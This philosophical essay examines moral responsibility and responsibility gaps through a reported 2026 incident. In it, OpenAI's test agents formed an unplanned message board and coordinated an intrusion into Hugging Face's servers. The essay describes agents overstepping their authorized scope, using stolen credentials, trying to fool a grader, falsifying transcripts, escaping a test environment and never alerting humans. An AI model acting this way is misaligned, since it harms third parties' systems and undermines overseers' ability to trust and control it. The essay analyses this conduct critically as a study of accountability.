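We also can't tell whether something is morally responsible from whether it is a legal person. Legal personhood lets something hold rights and duties in law, and legislatures can grant it for many reasons. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but nobody thinks the river does wrong when it floods a farm. An unincorporated club often isn't a legal person, though it may be able to deliberate, decide and act badly. Even if a court recognized the automated car seat company as a legal person and made it pay the injured children's families, the families would still have reason to ask whether anything in the company could understand why it should have fixed the buckle.

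## AI agents that cause harm no human intended

The automated car seat company is imaginary, but in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents together caused harm without any human telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents acted against the goals of their tasks.

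Much of the public evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which studies the risks of AI systems. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Most were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to search them. They warn that these search agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

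### A message board that nobody planned

Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. But the test's creators estimate that for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, the intended weakness can't be used to break in.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal server, and some found that they could leave messages there. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the server to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

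The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any proof they got that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such grader, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

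The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face later said that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The agents divided up the work. One took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and became a sort of manager. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The agents named "owners" for shared equipment and used the words "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop each other from interfering with it. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks and could help only other agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, different coordinators assigned agents to particular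 parts.

### Many agents or one

List thinks we have reason to believe in a group agent when we can't explain what a collective does without ascribing beliefs and goals to it. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and gave as its reason "We should obey collective." Sacrifices like this don't necessarily call for such an explanation, because people also make sacrifices for each other without forming a group agent. A striker, for example, may give up a month's wages for colleagues she has never met.

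The way the attack began is evidence against treating the group as a single agent. No vote or order started it. One agent found a way in, another confirmed that it worked and posted the result, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join. METR had its AI helpers classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 seemed to want information about the grader or access to it, and only 25 had an assignment from another agent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, the agents' individual aims explain most of the attack.

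The agents were also very similar. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on a single internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. When hundreds of copies of one model react to the same news in the same way, they may share a disposition without having decided anything together.

Some small teams are better candidates for group agency. One team had agreed that only the owner of a file on the server could write to it, but the file disappeared while the owner was unresponsive. Another member looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the member and accepted the change. The team's rules and precedents shaped what its members did, but two friends carrying a sofa also follow a plan without forming a third agent. Other parts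 of the board were much less orderly. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it.

The board as a whole was therefore probably not a group agent, though some teams may briefly have been. OpenAI is a much clearer case of a group agent, if companies are agents at all. We could even count the AI agents among its members, which would make it a mixed group of the kind Storrs-Fox describes. That alone wouldn't mean OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. If a bank clerk robs the shop next door in her lunch break, the bank hasn't robbed it. But the agents were doing OpenAI's work on OpenAI's equipment, and they were pursuing a high score because OpenAI had set them a test. They were more like a lorry driver who breaks her employer's written rules to meet its delivery targets.

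### Moral judgment on the board

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons but kept using stolen credentials. A third called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for this agent's name so that people could honour it.

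METR found that ethical concerns seldom limited what agents did, and found no agent that tried to alert a human. One agent dealt with its doubts by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These remarks make it less certain that the members were non-responsible. An agent that can see that an intrusion is wrong, and refuse to join it for that reason, has at least part of the capacity for moral judgment that List requires. The agents that went ahead may have had this capacity too, since nearly all of them ran on the same model. Someone who knows he is doing wrong but follows the crowd isn't exempt from blame. If the same is true of these agents, the incident isn't an example of a collective of non-responsible members.

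Alternatively, the agents may have written the kind of thing people with scruples write, and these words may have had little to do with what they did next. The stated scruples rarely had any effect, which supports this interpretation, but the refusal counts against it. Researchers could test it by giving the same research model similar cases that differ only in the morally relevant facts. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

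The board came closest to making a moral judgment when one agent considered emailing a researcher from a hacked account to ask for access to a private dataset. The agent had found a way to send the email but wasn't sure the plan was appropriate, so it asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped it.

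Here a moral consideration changed an agent's behavior through a shared procedure. But if anything judged that sending the email would be wrong, it was the agent that vetoed it. The board would then have taken this judgment from one member, much as a company takes judgments from its ethics committee, rather than forming it from members that had made none. The veto is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model that had only learned to avoid social engineering would also have vetoed the email. METR thinks the vetoing agent probably took part in the attack.

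The board's rules could also make its members less careful. The agents had introduced holds and vetoes mainly to protect shared equipment. But one agent that had obtained credentials for an outside cloud service noted no holds on using them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. Some agents that noticed a breach reported it to the board and treated that as enough. An agent working alone would have had no peers to excuse it and no board to report to, so the collective may have judged worse than its members would have separately.

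### Control and answering for the attack

The agents could stop particular actions, as they did with the email, but they had no procedure for calling off the whole attack. An agent that objected could only stay out of it while hundreds of others carried on. By contrast, a company's directors can cancel a project even when most of its staff want to continue.

It is harder to say whether the agents could have given up their aim. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. That aim emerged from what the agents did together, like the port programs' aim of excluding newcomers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, which might explain why they took orders from strangers. But the scope METR agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. If training left the agents unable to abandon an impossible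 task, they had much less control than agents that could have abandoned it and didn't.

The agents' mistake about whether simple cheating would work on the grader doesn't excuse them, because many of them correctly believed that Hugging Face was off limits.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Since then, nobody has been able to take a complaint to the collective. Its messages survive, but it has no money or spokesman, and access to the model behind most of its members is restricted. OpenAI could start new copies of the model, show them the messages and ask for an apology. But the copies would have no authority to apologize for the original 700, just as a historian who has read a company's archives has no authority to apologize for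 the company.

The agents may still deserve blame, as a dead murderer does, but blaming them can't lead to an explanation, compensation or reform. OpenAI can provide all three, although at first it didn't know its agents were involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. In August it published a technical report with plans for better security, monitoring and training.

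### The people and the company

List thinks that humans are responsible for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they enacted them (as a knowing and willing operator does), authorized them (as an owner or regulator does), or designed the system.

| Role | What people and OpenAI did | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | Researchers launched the test, but no human is known to have directed the attack | What they noticed while the agents were running |
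| Authorizing | OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July | Who approved it, and what they knew |
| Designing | OpenAI trained the models and let the agents share a server | How training contributed to the agents' behaviour |

OpenAI's approval of the restart matters most, because it came after several warnings. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. On 26 June an agent gained full control of the shared server. On 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it went down. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had given agents control, and switched to a fresh copy of the server. It then approved the restart, and by the next day agents were sending each other messages through the new copy.

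If whoever approved the restart knew about the message boards, they took a serious risk with other people's systems. If nobody had told them, the fault may lie in how the company passed on warnings, and each person's share of the blame may be small. Fortune reports that OpenAI has admitted some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's choices as a designer are also open to criticism. It ran the models with reduced safeguards, which is understandable when testing how well they can attack software. But OpenAI also claims that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which suggests that it had a useful precaution and didn't apply it to agents whose task was to break into systems.

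The people who wrote the test also contributed to the attack by unintentionally including impossible tasks, as did Hugging Face, whose software had two flaws that the agents exploited. But it is doubtful that either is to blame, just as a householder with a weak lock isn't to blame for a burglary.

### Whether a responsibility gap remains

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In the passage List quotes, he says the manufacturer or operator of such a machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so can't be responsible for it. Society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

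List denies that unpredictability always excuses a manufacturer, and the Hugging Face case supports him. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted which company its agents would attack or how. A tiger's keeper can't predict whom it will bite either, but he is still to blame if he leaves the cage open. OpenAI's responsibility likewise depends on whether it could have foreseen this type of harm. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued the company and argued that it could have. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he alleges that OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate oversight, in a flawed test environment. No court had tested these claims when the suit was reported.

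Each incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. The complaint alleges that an agent escaped its test environment again on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

Johannes Himmelreich gave a more precise definition of a responsibility gap in 2019. In the version that List adapts from him, a gap occurs when three conditions hold:

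1. A merely minimal agent does something. This is an agent that can act but that we don't regard as responsible.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for what it did.
3. A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The third condition clearly holds, since we would blame people who broke into a company to cheat on a test. Whether the first holds depends on whether the agents were moral agents. If they were, they were not merely minimal agents and could be blamed themselves. If they weren't, each may meet the first condition separately, even if the board as a whole was never an agent.

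The second condition is the hardest to settle. Suppose California is right and OpenAI was reckless. The company would deserve a lot of blame for exposing Hugging Face to an attack, but less than if it had ordered one, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. If 700 human contractors had carried out the attack, they would all have been deliberate wrongdoers, in addition to their reckless employer. But if the AI agents were non-responsible, the employer was the only wrongdoer, so nobody would be to blame for a deliberate intrusion, and in that sense there would be a gap.

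A similar gap exists whenever a careless owner's dog bites a child. We can blame the owner for carelessness, but we can't blame anyone for malice, and this doesn't usually trouble us. Himmelreich accepts that his definition covers the actions of animals, and List agrees with him that some gaps are less worrying than others. If the warnings were as clear as California claims, the gap left by the Hugging Face attack is probably one of the less worrying ones. It would be more worrying if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, because then nobody would deserve any blame for an intrusion that hundreds of agents planned and carried out.

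### Responses to the gap

One response is to accept the gap, blame people and companies for what they did, and treat the rest of the harm like storm damage. List objects that a storm has no goals, whereas these harms come from what an agent does. This difference is real and explains why people look for someone to blame. But a fox also has goals, and we accept that nobody may be to blame when it kills a hen. Anyone who refuses to accept the gap has to show that something else meets the conditions for blame.

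Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage even if Hugging Face couldn't prove who knew what on 7 July, and developers would have a reason to make their systems safer and buy insurance. But a developer that had taken every precaution would owe as much as one that had ignored its own researchers, so strict liability can't replace a judgment about blame. California, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. It wants financial penalties and an order requiring the company to deal with the danger.

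In 2016, Luciano Floridi proposed that when a harm results from many small steps, none of them wrong in itself, responsibility should be spread over the whole network that produced it. By default, he would hold everyone and everything that made a causal difference fully responsible, whatever they intended, though this default can be overridden. The aim is to give every part of the network a reason to prevent the harm from happening again.

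Floridi's proposal fits some of the human contributions well. Including an impossible task in a test and letting programs share a server are each innocent, but together they helped bring about the attack. Many of the agents' own steps, however, such as using stolen credentials, were not innocent. The proposal would also make Hugging Face responsible by default for an attack on itself, because its software let the agents in. Floridi could say that the default should be overridden here, or that he is assigning the task of making improvements, not blame. The second answer is more plausible, but then his proposal, like strict liability, doesn't establish who deserves blame.

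Blaming the collective of agents would fill the gap only if the collective was fit to be blamed, and the evidence for that is weak. The board probably wasn't a single agent, it had no procedure for judging or stopping the attack, and whatever moral judgment it showed seems to have come from individual members. A longer-lasting and better organized group of agents might qualify, but it would have to be able to judge and stop such an attack as a group.

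List proposes preventing such gaps in advance. He thinks society should permit powerful organizations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible, and autonomous AI systems only if the systems themselves, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Either may also need assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation.

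Both proposals apply to this case, since it involves a powerful company as well as its AI systems. But the agents were in an internal test, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a regulator that licensed only finished products would have missed them. Nobody could have applied for a licence for the message board either, because nobody planned it. A licensing rule would have to apply to whoever runs many agents at once, and cover what the agents might do together. Even then, a legal representative can take over the duty to pay for what the agents do, but not the blame for a deliberate intrusion that the representative neither wanted nor knew about.

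List also discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", which would record what they do as a flight recorder does on an aircraft. The Hugging Face agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts to fool the grader they thought would read them, which shows why AI systems must not be able to tamper with such a recorder. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All of those it noticed were small tests, but investigators may have missed more skilful ones.

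### Whether blaming the agents protects their makers

One objection to blaming the agents is that it helps the company that built and ran them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, apply this objection to the Hugging Face case, which a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if investigators concentrate on how the models behaved, and neglect the test environment and managers' decisions, they may make the company's defence for it. Véliz warns more generally that designers will hide behind their algorithms.

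A defender of collective blame can reply, following Erskine, that one party's responsibility isn't necessarily reduced because others are responsible too. OpenAI's responsibility for approving the restart doesn't depend on whether the AI agents are also responsible. List insists that nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful act because "the algorithm did it", and his three roles would apply to people even if the agents were also to blame.

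This reply shows that blaming the agents needn't excuse OpenAI, but Nguyen and colleagues are worried about what investigators will actually do. Their concern has some basis. If people tend to divide blame between agents, as they did in one of the experiments by Meier and colleagues, a company that calls its agents rogue may attract less blame, even if it deserves just as much. Calling them rogue could also hurt the company, though. If OpenAI's agents were so independent that it couldn't control them, it needs to explain why it started tens of thousands of them on a shared server.

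Studying the agents can also help establish what the company did wrong. Without the transcripts, outsiders might not have known that the instructions prohibited other methods, that many tasks were impossible, or that the agents had broken into the shared server before. But the questions that OpenAI and METR agreed on covered the models, their instructions, the test and the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. To judge the company fairly, investigators would also need to find out who approved the restart on 7 July, what that person had heard about the message boards, and whether anyone had argued for waiting.
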